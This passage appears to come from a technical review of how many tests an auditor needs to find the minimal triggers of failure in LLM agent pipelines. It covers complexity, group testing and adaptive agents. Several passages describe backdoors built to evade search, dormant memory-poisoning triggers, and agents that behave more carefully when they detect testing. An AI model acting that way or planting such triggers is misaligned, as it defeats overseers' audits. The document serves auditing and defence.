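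For a long time, it was unclear whether a better method existed. In 2014, Bazgan and colleagues could report only that a ratio below 1.36 was out of reach. A limit of 2 was known to follow from the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable in a pair determines the value of the other. The conjecture states that it can be NP-hard to distinguish lists in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from lists in which almost none can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that even a poor approximation to such problems can be extremely hard to find.

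Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. An internal AI model produced the proof. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the model's results, another of its papers proves the limit for vertex cover directly, without using the conjecture. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 2 by any fixed amount, so the simple method already has essentially the best possible guarantee.

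The proof also strengthens a result that Feige and Kogan had derived from the conjecture. They considered networks where every agent has a threshold of two and at most five neighbours. Finding a target set within any constant factor of the smallest is now known to be NP-hard for these networks.

### Triggers in the input of a neural network

Finding the smallest trigger can also be hard for a single neural network, even if the auditor knows all its parameters. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied models that take a fixed list of on/off features and return yes or no. They compared neural networks with decision trees and with perceptrons, which add up weighted features and check whether the total reaches a threshold.

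If "yes" means that the run fails, their results cover both the smallest change that turns a pass into a failure and the smallest sufficient part, which guarantees a failure whatever the rest of the input contains:

| Problem | Decision tree | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Check whether a part is sufficient | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
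| Find the smallest sufficient part | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In a perceptron, each feature moves the total by a fixed amount, so the auditor can find the smallest change by flipping features, starting with those that move the total furthest towards the threshold, until the total crosses it. In a neural network with several layers, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so this method doesn't work.

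A proposed change is easy to check, because the auditor only has to calculate the result for one new input. A sufficient part, however, has to cause failure with every possible version of the rest of the input. If the part is one word in a 40-word note, and each of the other 39 words can only be present or absent, there are 2³⁹ versions, or about 550 billion. A single version that passes shows that the part is not sufficient, so the check is in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer is easy to verify.

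To find the smallest sufficient part, the auditor has to search through many parts, each of which is already hard to check. The problem therefore belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe is larger than NP. Even with a machine that instantly answered every question in NP, finding the smallest sufficient part would probably still be harder than finding the smallest change in a perceptron.

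Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, covered the remaining kind of trigger, the smallest part of the input that still causes the failure when the rest is deleted. They replaced deleted features with a fixed baseline value and showed that finding this part is NP-complete for neural networks. It is also NP-hard to approximate within a ratio of *n*^(1 − ε) for any ε > 0, where *n* is the number of features. Returning the whole input already achieves a ratio of at most *n*, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better ratio unless P = NP.

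These networks are simpler than the language models inside agents, which read text of varying length and write long answers, so the results don't automatically apply to a particular language model. But they do show that the smallest trigger can be hard to find even with full access to a model's weights.

#### Parts that usually cause a failure

An auditor might call part of an input sufficient if keeping it fixed leads to failure in most versions of the rest of the input, instead of all of them. This looser standard makes the problem harder in one respect. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), an efficient algorithm can find a sufficient part of a decision tree's input that contains no smaller sufficient part. Finding such a part is NP-hard if it only has to produce the result with a set probability.

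In the easy version, adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, so an algorithm can safely try removing one feature at a time. With probabilities, fixing another feature can lower the failure rate as well as raise it. Suppose a run has two features and passes only if feature 1 is on and feature 2 is off. If each feature is independently on half the time, 75 percent of runs fail. With feature 1 fixed as on, only 50 percent fail, and with both fixed as on, all of them do. If the auditor requires a failure rate of at least 70 percent, the empty set and the full set both qualify, but feature 1 alone does not.

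### When agents recover

In target set selection, a faulty agent is assumed to stay faulty, so adding a fault never reduces the number of faulty agents. A pipeline whose agents can recover may lack this property, called monotonicity, because one fault can set off an alarm or a restart that clears another.

In a monotone pipeline, an auditor can check whether any trigger exists by calculating the outcome once with every possible fault included. If the pipeline still passes, no smaller set of faults can make it fail. Without monotonicity, a pass with all 20 possible faults does not rule out failure under any of the other 1,048,575 sets.

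If agents can recover from errors, even deciding whether a trigger exists is NP-hard. An error may then survive only when some other agent is *not* faulty. Together with agents that act as AND and OR gates, this is enough to represent any logical formula, with each possible fault as a true-or-false variable. Asking whether some set of faults makes the pipeline fail is then the same as asking whether some values make the formula true, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem.

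Recovery can also prevent a run from settling. When faulty agents stay faulty, the spread ends after at most *n* − 1 rounds in a network of *n* agents, because every round of spread adds at least one faulty agent. But if two agents start with 105 and 105,000 and each adopts the other's last figure, they will swap the two figures forever. If each agent is either faulty or not, 30 agents have about 1.07 billion possible combined states, and a run may pass through a large share of them before it fails or starts to repeat.

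### Unlimited memory and fixed horizons

If the number of states is finite, an auditor can in principle calculate every run until it fails, ends or returns to an earlier state. This is impossible if the agents have unlimited memory.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Deciding whether a fault is a trigger can require solving this problem. Any program can be built into a pipeline that has one possible fault, a switch in its shared memory. With the switch off, the pipeline works normally and passes. With the switch on, an agent runs the program one step at a time, keeps the program's working data in the shared memory, and sends a wrong order if the program ever stops. The switch is therefore a trigger exactly when the program stops.

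No algorithm can decide, for every pipeline, whether it has a trigger, because such an algorithm would also solve Turing's halting problem. Mathematicians call such problems undecidable. This limit holds whether or not P = NP, and a faster computer would not help.

Setting a fixed horizon, a maximum length for each run, makes the problem decidable again. The manufacturer's specification allows at most 50 model calls per run. With 20 possible faults, the auditor has to check at most 2²⁰ runs of 50 calls each, or about 52 million calls. This gives a complete answer for the listed faults if the harness actually stops every run at 50 calls. If the pipeline can continue, the audit would miss a failure on call 51.

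Limiting the memory also makes the problem decidable, but this is of little practical use without a horizon, because one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

### From a hard problem to a real audit

It would be a mistake to conclude from these results that auditors can't find smallest triggers. Apart from undecidability, that conclusion requires several premises:

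1. P ≠ NP, or a similar assumption, is true.
2. The pipeline has many possible faults, and its smallest trigger may contain many of them.
3. The method has to work on every possible pipeline.
4. The auditor needs the smallest trigger, or one guaranteed to be close to it.

P ≠ NP is a reasonable assumption, though nobody has proved it. The question was still open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) discussed what a solution could mean for encryption in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. A few days earlier, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent after AI systems refuted a related assumption, then raised it slightly when they proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

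The refuted assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, stated that satisfiability problems with *n* variables and three variables per clause need at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an algorithm from OpenAI that needs fewer steps than that when *n* is large, though still far too many to count as efficient. The algorithm brings no improvement for many other NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. NP-hardness still rules out efficient algorithms if P ≠ NP, but it does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. The exponential-time hypothesis had also been a reason to believe that FPT and W[P] are different. The refutation removes that argument but doesn't show that the two classes are the same.

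The smallest trigger is often small enough to find by checking every possible set of faults up to its size. A list of 200 possible faults has 19,900 pairs, so testing every single fault and every pair takes 20,100 runs, or less than six hours at one second per run. Triples add another 1,313,400 runs and about 15 days, though several computers could divide the work. Each additional fault in the set multiplies the time, so this method becomes impractical at around four or five faults. But small triggers are often the ones that matter most, and checking every single fault and pair can establish that no one or two of the listed faults make this run fail.

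Hardness results also describe the worst cases, and a real pipeline may be easier to audit. In the example with six checkers, only source A misleads checker 3 and only source B misleads checker 6, so every trigger must include both. Together, A and B mislead all six checkers, so they are the smallest trigger. An auditor can find it without comparing sets of sources.

Programs called solvers apply many such shortcuts. The auditor writes the problem as a list of constraints, such as "at least one of A and C" for checker 1, and asks for the fewest sources that satisfy all of them. Airlines use solvers to assign crews to flights, even though that problem is also NP-hard. If a solver runs out of time, it can usually give a range, such as four to six faults for the smallest trigger. Alvaro and colleagues also used a logic solver in their search at Netflix, and the structure of the system kept the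 number of experiments small.

A solver that works on one system may not work on the next. Bassan and colleagues note that their hardness results do not directly determine how long practical shortcuts take, but also that many existing methods for neural networks have trouble with large inputs. An auditor will often have to try a solver on a system to find out whether it works there.

To support a safety claim, an auditor needs the smallest trigger, but a 1-minimal trigger is usually enough for diagnosis. In a monotone pipeline, the auditor can find a 1-minimal trigger by trying to remove each of the *n* faults once.

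All these calculations require a complete description of how the agents respond, which auditors of language models do not have. Without one, auditors need at least 20,100 runs of the pipeline to check 20,100 sets of faults, and several times as many if the agents behave randomly.

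## How many tests a black-box audit needs

A black-box auditor can only run the pipeline and observe the results, so the main constraint is the number of runs. This constraint is separate from NP-hardness, because unlimited computing power would help the auditor choose tests and analyse results but would not reveal how the agents respond to untried inputs.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a pipeline fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance that *m* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*m*. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs this to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* runs. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.)

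An auditor who draws test inputs at random needs 1,000 tests on average to find a trigger that appears in one of every 1,000 inputs. A 95 percent chance of finding it requires 2,996 tests, and a 99 percent chance requires 4,606 (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*).

The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can conclude from tests that all pass. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent or more, 3,000 test runs would all pass less than 5 percent of the time, so the rate is probably below 0.1 percent. A company that runs the pipeline 10,000 times a year could still expect almost ten failures.

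This conclusion holds only for inputs like the ones in the tests. Suppose a dot appears in one of every 10,000 notes the manufacturer receives, and every such note makes the original pipeline fail. An audit of 3,000 notes has a 74 percent chance of including none of them. If the manufacturer then opens a German office that writes 30 percent of its notes, all with a dot, the failure rate rises to about 30 percent, even though the audit was right about the old notes.

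Comparing the failure rates *p*₁ with a suspected trigger and *p*₀ without it takes about

*n* = 6.2 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

runs on each side, if the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing a real difference. In the partly repaired pipeline, a single dot raised the failure rate from 2 to 12 percent. Detecting that takes about 78 runs with the dot and 78 without. A rise from 2 to 7 percent would take about 210 runs on each side.

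The number of runs grows quickly when the auditor tests combinations of faults. Forty possible faults make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. At 78 runs each, the pairs take 60,840 runs and the triples take 770,640. At one minute per run, the triples alone would take about 535 days. Testing more combinations also produces more false alarms. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about 39 of 780 harmless pairs would look like triggers, and the auditor would have to retest them with new runs.

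### Testing many faults in one run

An auditor can often use far fewer tests by injecting many faults at once. Robert Dorfman proposed a similar form of group testing in 1943 to reduce the number of syphilis tests for US Army recruits. As Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) explain in *Group Testing*, a laboratory can mix blood from many soldiers and test the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, and only positive mixtures need further tests.

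If a pipeline is monotone, a run that passes with 20 faults rules out each of those faults, and all 190 pairs of them, as triggers. A fault may be harmful only in combination with another, whereas a single infected blood sample is enough to make a pooled test positive. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) describes this version of the problem, called complex group testing, in which a test is positive only if it contains every fault in a harmful combination.

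D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, solve it by repeated halving. Suppose faults 13 and 27 together are the only trigger among 40 faults. An auditor using their approach could find it as follows:

1. Inject all 40 faults. The run fails, so a trigger exists.
2. Look for the shortest failing list that starts with fault 1, by testing the first 20, 30, 25, 28, 27 and 26 faults. The first 27 fail and the first 26 pass, so fault 27 belongs to a trigger.
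3. Keep fault 27 and search the first 26 in the same way, adding the first 13, 7, 10 and 12 to it. The run fails with the first 13 but not with the first 12, so fault 13 belongs to the trigger too.
4. Inject only faults 13 and 27. The run fails, so these two are enough.
5. Inject everything except fault 13, then everything except fault 27. Both runs pass, so every trigger contains both.

These 14 tests find the pair and prove that no smaller trigger exists. No method could use many fewer tests. Each test either passes or fails, so *T* tests have at most 2^*T* possible sets of results. Telling 780 pairs apart therefore takes at least 10 tests, and telling 9,880 triples apart takes at least 14.

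For *t* possible faults and up to *s* minimal triggers of at most ℓ faults each, the search takes about *s*ℓ log₂ *t* tests when *t* is large. This count assumes adaptive testing, in which the auditor uses each result to choose the next test. An auditor who plans every test in advance can run them in parallel but needs many more. For triggers that are pairs, D'yachkov and colleagues report that the number of tests planned in advance grows almost as fast as the cube of the number of triggers, instead of in proportion to it.

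When a pipeline behaves randomly, each test has to be repeated, as in delta debugging. If the failure rates are the same as in that example, 80 percent with the trigger and 5 percent without, running each of the 14 tests nine times gives an 89 percent chance that all 14 majority results are right. That takes 126 runs, whereas testing each of the 780 pairs nine times would take 7,020.

If the pipeline is not monotone, one of the 40 faults may set off an alarm that makes the first test pass and ends the search too early. Leaving out faults known to set off alarms helps, as does injecting smaller groups, though smaller groups rule out fewer combinations per run.

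### Covering every pair

A covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once, and it doesn't rely on monotonicity to achieve this. For any two faults that can each be on or off, the list must include tests with both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on.

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact size of the shortest list of tests. For *k* on/off settings, it is the smallest *N* for which *k* is at most the number of ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ items from *N* − 1. Six tests are enough for ten settings, and nine are enough for 40. So few are needed because each test of 40 settings covers one combination for all 780 pairs at once.

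Triples need more tests, but still far fewer than one for each of the 9,880 triples. Each triple has eight on/off combinations, so there are 79,040 to cover. If the auditor turns each fault on or off at random, a test misses any given combination with probability 7/8. After 85 such tests, the expected number of uncovered combinations is below one, so some list of 85 tests must cover them all.

The partly repaired pipeline shows how an array can mislead. It takes five tests to cover every pair of four faults:

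| Test | Dot in salesperson's note | Dot in manager's note | Old forecast from memory | Slow booking reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On | On | 80,000 units scheduled |
| 2 | Off | Off | Off | On | 105,000 units scheduled |
| 3 | Off | Off | On | Off | 80,000 units scheduled |
| 4 | Off | On | Off | Off | Stops and asks a person |
| 5 | On | Off | Off | Off | Stops and asks a person |

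Tests 1 and 3 fail in the same way, so the auditor can reasonably blame the old forecast for both. But the two dots are also a trigger. In test 1, they cause the forecasting agent to save a forecast of 105, which the auditor doesn't see because the memory then returns 80,000. The auditor would see this mistake only by running the array again after someone repairs the memory.

A failing test also doesn't identify the pair responsible. Each test in an array for 40 faults contains 780 pairs of settings, so the auditor needs to run more tests, for example with delta debugging, to isolate the cause. Some combinations may also be impossible. For example, the memory cannot return an old forecast and no forecast at the same time. Serra and colleagues note that finding the shortest array is NP-hard with such restrictions, though a slightly longer one is usually good enough.

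Testing every pair of settings is useful only if the important triggers are small. *Combinatorial testing*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one or two interacting factors cause most software failures and that researchers have found none that needed more than six. NIST therefore regards testing every combination of four to six settings as close to exhaustive. This evidence comes from conventional software, however, and a trigger in a pipeline of agents may depend on the wording of a whole conversation, which is hard to divide into a few settings.

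### Triggers that give no warning

Group testing takes few runs because one result gives information about many combinations. Several recent papers prove how many tests an auditor needs when a single result doesn't do this.

Srivastava starts with a passive auditor, who draws test inputs at random and estimates the failure rate in real use. Imagine two pipelines that behave identically except on inputs containing a trigger. Let ε be the share of test inputs with the trigger, δ the share in real use, and *L* the difference in failure rate that the trigger makes in the unsafe pipeline. After *m* tests, the auditor's average error for at least one of the pipelines is at least

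(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

With probability at least (1 − ε)^*m*, no test contains the trigger and both pipelines give the same results. The auditor must then give both the same estimate, although their true failure rates differ by at least δ*L*. If dots appear in one of every 10,000 test notes and 30 percent of real notes, and always cause a failure, the average error after 3,000 tests is at least 5.6 percentage points.

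This bound doesn't hold for an auditor who suspects that dots are the trigger and writes notes containing them. To cover auditors who choose their own inputs, Srivastava picks the triggers at random. Each possible input is a trigger with probability ε, independently of the others. However the auditor chooses inputs, *m* tests therefore find a trigger with probability at most *m*ε, and the average error is at least (ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε).

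This bound does not show that an adaptive auditor can overlook a common failure. With ε = 0.001, *L* = 1 and 100 tests, the guaranteed error is only about 0.02 percentage points, and a randomly chosen set of triggers is, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests.

Srivastava assumes that whoever supplies the real inputs has a secret key for making triggers, and that an auditor without the key cannot work them out in any practical amount of time. Every real input can then be a trigger while the audit finds nothing. This result depends on the auditor having limited computing power and on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption. It fits a deliberately planted backdoor much better than a misread number.

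#### One trigger among many candidates

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, study a search among *M* candidates of which exactly one is real. Their examples are programs trained by reinforcement learning that all earn the same reward but behave differently in one rare situation. Suppose each test can expose at most *b* candidates. After *n* tests, the auditor identifies the right one with probability at most

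(*nb* + 1) / *M*

The tests can examine at most *nb* candidates. If the right one isn't among them, the auditor must guess from the rest, which adds at most 1/*M* to the overall chance of success. With *b* = 1 and 1,024 candidates, a 90 percent chance of success takes 921 tests.

The audit would need 701 tests for the 780 pairs of faults, compared with 14 in the search by halving. Halving takes fewer tests because a run with 20 faults examines 190 pairs at once in a monotone pipeline. If any additional fault would hide the trigger, each run examines only one pair, however the tests are chosen.

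A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. Shihab and colleagues give the example of a program that crosses an eight-by-eight grid by one of 3,432 shortest routes. An auditor can ask which way the program moves from the starting square and then from each square it reaches. Each answer rules out many routes, so 14 questions are enough to identify the one the program takes.

Randomness makes a hidden trigger harder to find. Suppose one of *M* candidates slightly changes how often a certain result occurs, and the rest have no effect. The auditor then needs on the order of *M*/β runs, where β is the average evidence from one run of the right candidate. This is proved by adding up the evidence. If the auditor spreads *n* runs over the *M* candidates, the right one gets about *n*/*M* of them on average. The total evidence is therefore about *n*β/*M*, which has to reach a fixed level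 before the auditor can be confident.

If a result normally occurs half the time and the trigger raises that by 8 percentage points, testing 64 candidates takes on the order of 10,000 runs. A rise of 2 points takes about 160,000, because a shift a quarter as large needs 16 times as many runs. The true minimum could differ from these figures by a constant factor.

#### Finding any trigger that works

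In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) ask how many tests an auditor needs to find any trigger that works reliably, since an auditor may not need a particular one. The auditor examines an image classifier with a backdoor, meaning that a hidden pattern makes it give a chosen wrong label. The auditor has a list of possible classifiers but doesn't know which one is in use. In each test, the auditor adds a pattern to an image and sees the label the classifier returns.

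They constructed two families of classifiers in which the same patterns work equally well and, averaged over the family, each test returns each label equally often. In the first family, the labels from unsuccessful patterns divide the main group of possible classifiers in half each time. In the second, such a label may rule out only one. With 48 possible classifiers, the best strategies need these numbers of tests in the worst case:

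| What the auditor learns from a test | One pattern works | Two patterns work |
|---|---|---|
| The label, first family | 5 | 4 |
| The label, second family | 15 | 8 |
| Only whether the pattern worked | 47 | 23 |

Hwang and Seok trained real image classifiers for the case with one working pattern. All 6,048 responses in the two families, at three sizes, matched the design. The classifiers were built to behave this way, so the experiment shows that trained networks can do so, but not that they often do.

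The result means that how many tests an auditor needs to search for triggers depends both on the triggers' success rates and on how much the auditor learns from tests that do not find one.

### Partial failures as clues

Suppose a trigger consists of three faults out of 40, and each correct fault produces a visible sign of trouble. The auditor can find the first fault by testing each one alone, which takes at most 40 tests. Adding the other faults to it one at a time finds the second in at most 39 more tests, and repeating this with the remaining faults finds the third in at most 38, for a total of at most 117. If nothing happens until exactly the right three faults are present, the auditor has to try the triples one by one, which takes almost 5,000 tests on average.

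Many ordinary faults do give these signs. For example, the forecasting agent asks a question when only one note contains a dot. Beam search and Hui and colleagues' tool both rely on such partial signals.

Faults also tend to follow patterns. A forecasting agent that misreads "105.000" will probably misread "98.000" too, so one failing note points to thousands of others. The lower bounds leave out such patterns by design. Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden triggers. Shihab and colleagues say that their bounds hold only when each test reveals very little.

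A trigger also has to be rare to escape random testing. The committees that Shimao and colleagues studied changed their decisions after harmless rewordings that had no obvious pattern. The lack of a pattern makes these failures hard to explain, but random testing can still find them if they are common. If 8 of 20 wordings change a decision, an auditor who tries six of the 20 at random has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one of the 8.

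The bounds are therefore most relevant to triggers hidden on purpose. Hwang and Seok describe an existing attack on image classifiers that keeps a backdoor effective while making near-copies of its trigger less likely to work. This removes some of the partial successes that would guide a search. The bounds are more useful to an auditor who has to rule out sabotage than to one looking for misread numbers, for whom they can greatly overstate the number of tests needed.

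### What inside access is worth

An auditor who can read the messages between agents can more easily find partial signs of failure. Suppose the forecasting agent misreads 2 percent of notes and the checking agent misses 5 percent of the misread figures. The pipeline then fails in 0.1 percent of runs, and a black-box auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

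An auditor who reads the messages needs about 150 runs to see a misreading. Another 60 or so runs, each with an injected misreading, are enough to see the checking agent miss one. Both weaknesses therefore show up within about 210 runs, but the injected figures have to resemble natural mistakes, because a checking agent that always catches 105 might still miss 95,000.

More information can never increase the number of tests the best strategy needs, because the auditor can ignore it. Hwang and Seok prove this for any two kinds of feedback where the auditor could reconstruct the poorer kind from the richer one. For example, messages and final results together are richer than final results alone. In practice, though, reading long traces takes time, and an auditor can follow a misleading clue.

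An auditor with access to the harness's code can see which parts of it the tests have missed. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how well existing tests of agent software covered 98 points where the code uses a model's output to decide how to coordinate the agents' work. The tests tried every outcome at only 14 of these points and never reached 62 of them. Successful final results don't reveal such gaps. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) warns that success at the whole task doesn't reliably show which connections between agents and tools the tests have used.

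An auditor can test code that ordinary runs rarely reach by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns a chosen answer. If the real model gives that answer once in 1,000 runs, the auditor would need about 3,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The stand-in produces it in one run, which shows how the harness handles the answer but not how often the model would give it. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that stand-ins, traces and automatic checks made it faster to find the causes of failures, but its evidence is case studies without measurements.

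The value of access to the model's internals is less certain. Srivastava analyses a probe, a program that reads a model's internal state and guesses whether a trigger is active. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that it detects, α₀ the share of harmless inputs that it correctly leaves alone, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the real failure rate to within *e*, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to have

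18 / (γ²*e*²) × ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and as many from testing. For a probe that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of input, an error of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 48,700 of each.

But an auditor who has inputs from real use can run the pipeline on them and count the failures. A standard bound shows that 738 runs are enough for the same accuracy. The advantage over the passive auditor in Srivastava's comparison therefore comes from the real inputs, and the theorem doesn't show that the probe adds anything.

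A probe could help more when a trigger is often active without causing a failure. Suppose a trigger is active in 1 percent of runs and causes a failure in a tenth of those. An auditor would need about 3,000 runs to see a failure, but a probe that always detects the trigger would probably find it within 300. If the probe also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of runs without the trigger, those 300 runs would produce about 15 false alarms and three real ones, and the auditor would have to replay all 18 to tell them apart.

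## Testing systems that change between tests

An auditor who injects faults, shortens a failing note or counts failures over 3,000 runs treats all those runs as tests of one system. *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis's overview of how engineers check machines against their specifications, lists among the field's usual assumptions that the machine under test "does not change during the experiment".

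Many agent pipelines do change. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes with what it has experienced, and its experience includes the auditor's tests. (Adaptive testing is something else, and also works on systems that never change.)

### Five kinds of change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish agents by what they update: their model, their memory, their tools or their workflow. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same four groups. For an auditor, it is more useful to group the changes by the assumption they break, and to add two that do not require an agent to update itself deliberately:

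| What changes | Example at the manufacturer | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline keeps memory | The forecasting agent stores a rule about number formats | Every test starts from the same state |
| Agents rewrite their prompts, tools or weights | The logistics agent writes a new booking tool | An agent behaves the same way in every test |
| The pipeline rearranges which agents talk to which | The orchestrator stops using the checking agent | The list of components and connections stays the same |
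| Agents adjust to each other | After weeks of correct forecasts, the checking agent compares fewer of them with last year's sales | An agent behaves the same way in every test |
| An agent notices that it is being tested | The agent is more careful in the sandbox | Behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use |

Memory is the easiest kind of change to handle. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) write the memory update as *m*ₜ₊₁ = ψ(*m*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *m*ₜ is the memory at step *t*, *h*ₜ records what the agent observed, did and got back, and ψ is the rule for combining them. Whether a run fails then depends on both the input and the memory, so an auditor who restores the memory gets the same system back. If the agent has also rewritten its prompts or retrained its model, the auditor has to restore those too.

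Rearranging the agents can make a trigger smaller. For example, a failure might once have required both a misread forecast and a skipped check. If the orchestrator drops the checking agent, the misread forecast alone is enough to cause the failure, and a list of minimal cut sets made before the change is wrong.

Agents that adjust to each other are harder to test because their behavior can change even if nobody edits them. For example, replacing the forecasting agent with a better one may change how carefully the checking agent works, so the auditor has to retest both.

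If an agent detects that it is being tested, running more tests of the same kind does not help, because the agent may still behave differently in use. An auditor can make test runs look like ordinary work and compare them with a sample of real runs, but cannot rule out remaining differences.

### A trigger spread over several days

Suppose the forecasting agent now asks a person whenever it is unsure what a dot means, and keeps notes between runs. On Monday, a US supplier sends a price list and explains that its prices have a dot before the cents. The agent stores the rule "a dot marks decimals", and Monday's order goes through correctly. On Thursday, the German office asks for "105.000" units. The agent already has a rule for dots, so it doesn't ask and reads the number as 105.

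An auditor with a saved copy of the pipeline could run Thursday's order under different conditions:

| Monday's price list | Stored rule | Thursday's note | Result on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent | None | "105.000" | Asks a person |
| Sent | Present | "105,000" | 105,000 units scheduled |
| Sent | Present | "105.000" | 105 units scheduled, a failure |
| Sent | Deleted on Wednesday | "105.000" | Asks a person |

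The trigger is a sequence of two notes, each harmless without the other. Their order also matters, because if the German note had come first, the agent would have asked about it and could have stored the answer. An auditor who clears the memory before every test will miss this failure.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists an attack with the same structure, in which a stored memory stays dormant until a later input activates it. It also lists a benchmark in which a harmless memory changes how an agent interprets a request.

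Searching for such sequences from scratch takes many more tests as the sequences get longer. With 40 possible notes, there are 40 sequences of one note, 1,600 of two and 64,000 of three. Unrelated runs in between may also overwrite the memory.

Working backwards from a failure is much easier. Suppose the memory holds 200 entries on Thursday. The auditor can restore a copy and apply delta debugging to the entries. If one entry causes the failure, this takes at most about 15 tests of one run each, and the trace then shows that Monday's run wrote the entry. Deleting whole runs from the history instead would mean replaying several days for each test. Testing entries works less well if the agent merges them into summaries, because a summary may combine Monday's entry with many others.

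### Working out the state from outside

A black-box auditor cannot read the pipeline's memory, so it has to infer the contents from the pipeline's behavior. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s using finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of *n* states, and each input makes it produce an output and either change state or stay in the same one.

Suppose the forecasting agent's memory holds only two facts, giving it four possible states: whether it is working for the German or the US office, and whether it has a rule for that office's number format. The auditor can either ask the agent which office it is working for, which doesn't change its memory, or send it a note with "105.000" or "105,000". The agent schedules the units only if the note uses the current office's format and the agent has a rule for it. Otherwise it asks a person, and if the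 note uses the other office's format, it also deletes any rule it has.

No list of inputs fixed in advance can identify all four states. If the first note on the list reads "105.000" and the agent is working for the US office, the agent asks a person and ends up without a rule, whether or not it had one before. The auditor can then never find out which was the case. A list whose first note reads "105,000" has the same problem with the German office. But an auditor can identify the state with two inputs by first asking about the office and then sending the note that matches the answer.

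A preset distinguishing test is a fixed list of inputs for which every starting state gives a different series of outputs. In an adaptive test, each input depends on the previous outputs. Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*, proved that deciding whether a machine has a preset test is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited by a fixed power of the input's size. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. For some machines, the only preset tests are exponentially long.

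They also found an efficient algorithm that decides whether an adaptive test exists. According to Yannakakis's lecture slides *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, it takes time proportional to *dn* log *n* for a machine with *n* states and *d* possible inputs. When an adaptive test exists, its length grows no faster than *n*². Some machines have neither kind of test, because every input that would separate one pair of states merges another.

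#### When the machine is random

With a random machine, the same input can lead to different outputs and next states. *Distinguishing Tests for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Machines* (Alur, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) covers machines that follow known probabilities and machines for which only the possible moves are known. For both kinds, deciding whether a preset test exists is PSPACE-complete, and deciding whether an adaptive test exists is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

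So randomness reverses the order of difficulty, but adaptive tests are still no worse than preset ones, because any preset test can serve as an adaptive test that ignores the outputs. The decision is harder because the auditor has to plan for every possible series of outputs. Yenigun, Yevtushenko and Kushik (2018), who reviewed results of this kind, note that switching from preset to adaptive tests lowers the complexity only in some cases.

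However, if the input and output together always determine the next state, the auditor can track the state during the test, and Yannakakis reports that the problem can then be solved in polynomial time. An agent that reports every change to its memory comes closer to this case than one that updates its memory silently.

#### When the auditor cannot reset the machine

A reliable reset always returns the machine to the same initial state. The auditor can then manage randomness by repeating the same inputs from that state as often as necessary.

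A reset also shortens tests of deterministic machines. Suppose the auditor knows how a machine with *n* states and *d* possible inputs should behave, and wants to check every transition. With a reliable reset, Lee and Yannakakis give a test length proportional to *dn*³, and some machines require a test that long. Without one, the best general method in their overview chooses inputs at random and needs a length proportional to *dn*³ + *n*⁴ log *n*. For 100 states and 10 possible inputs, this is roughly 50 times the length with a reset, though constant factors could change the ratio.

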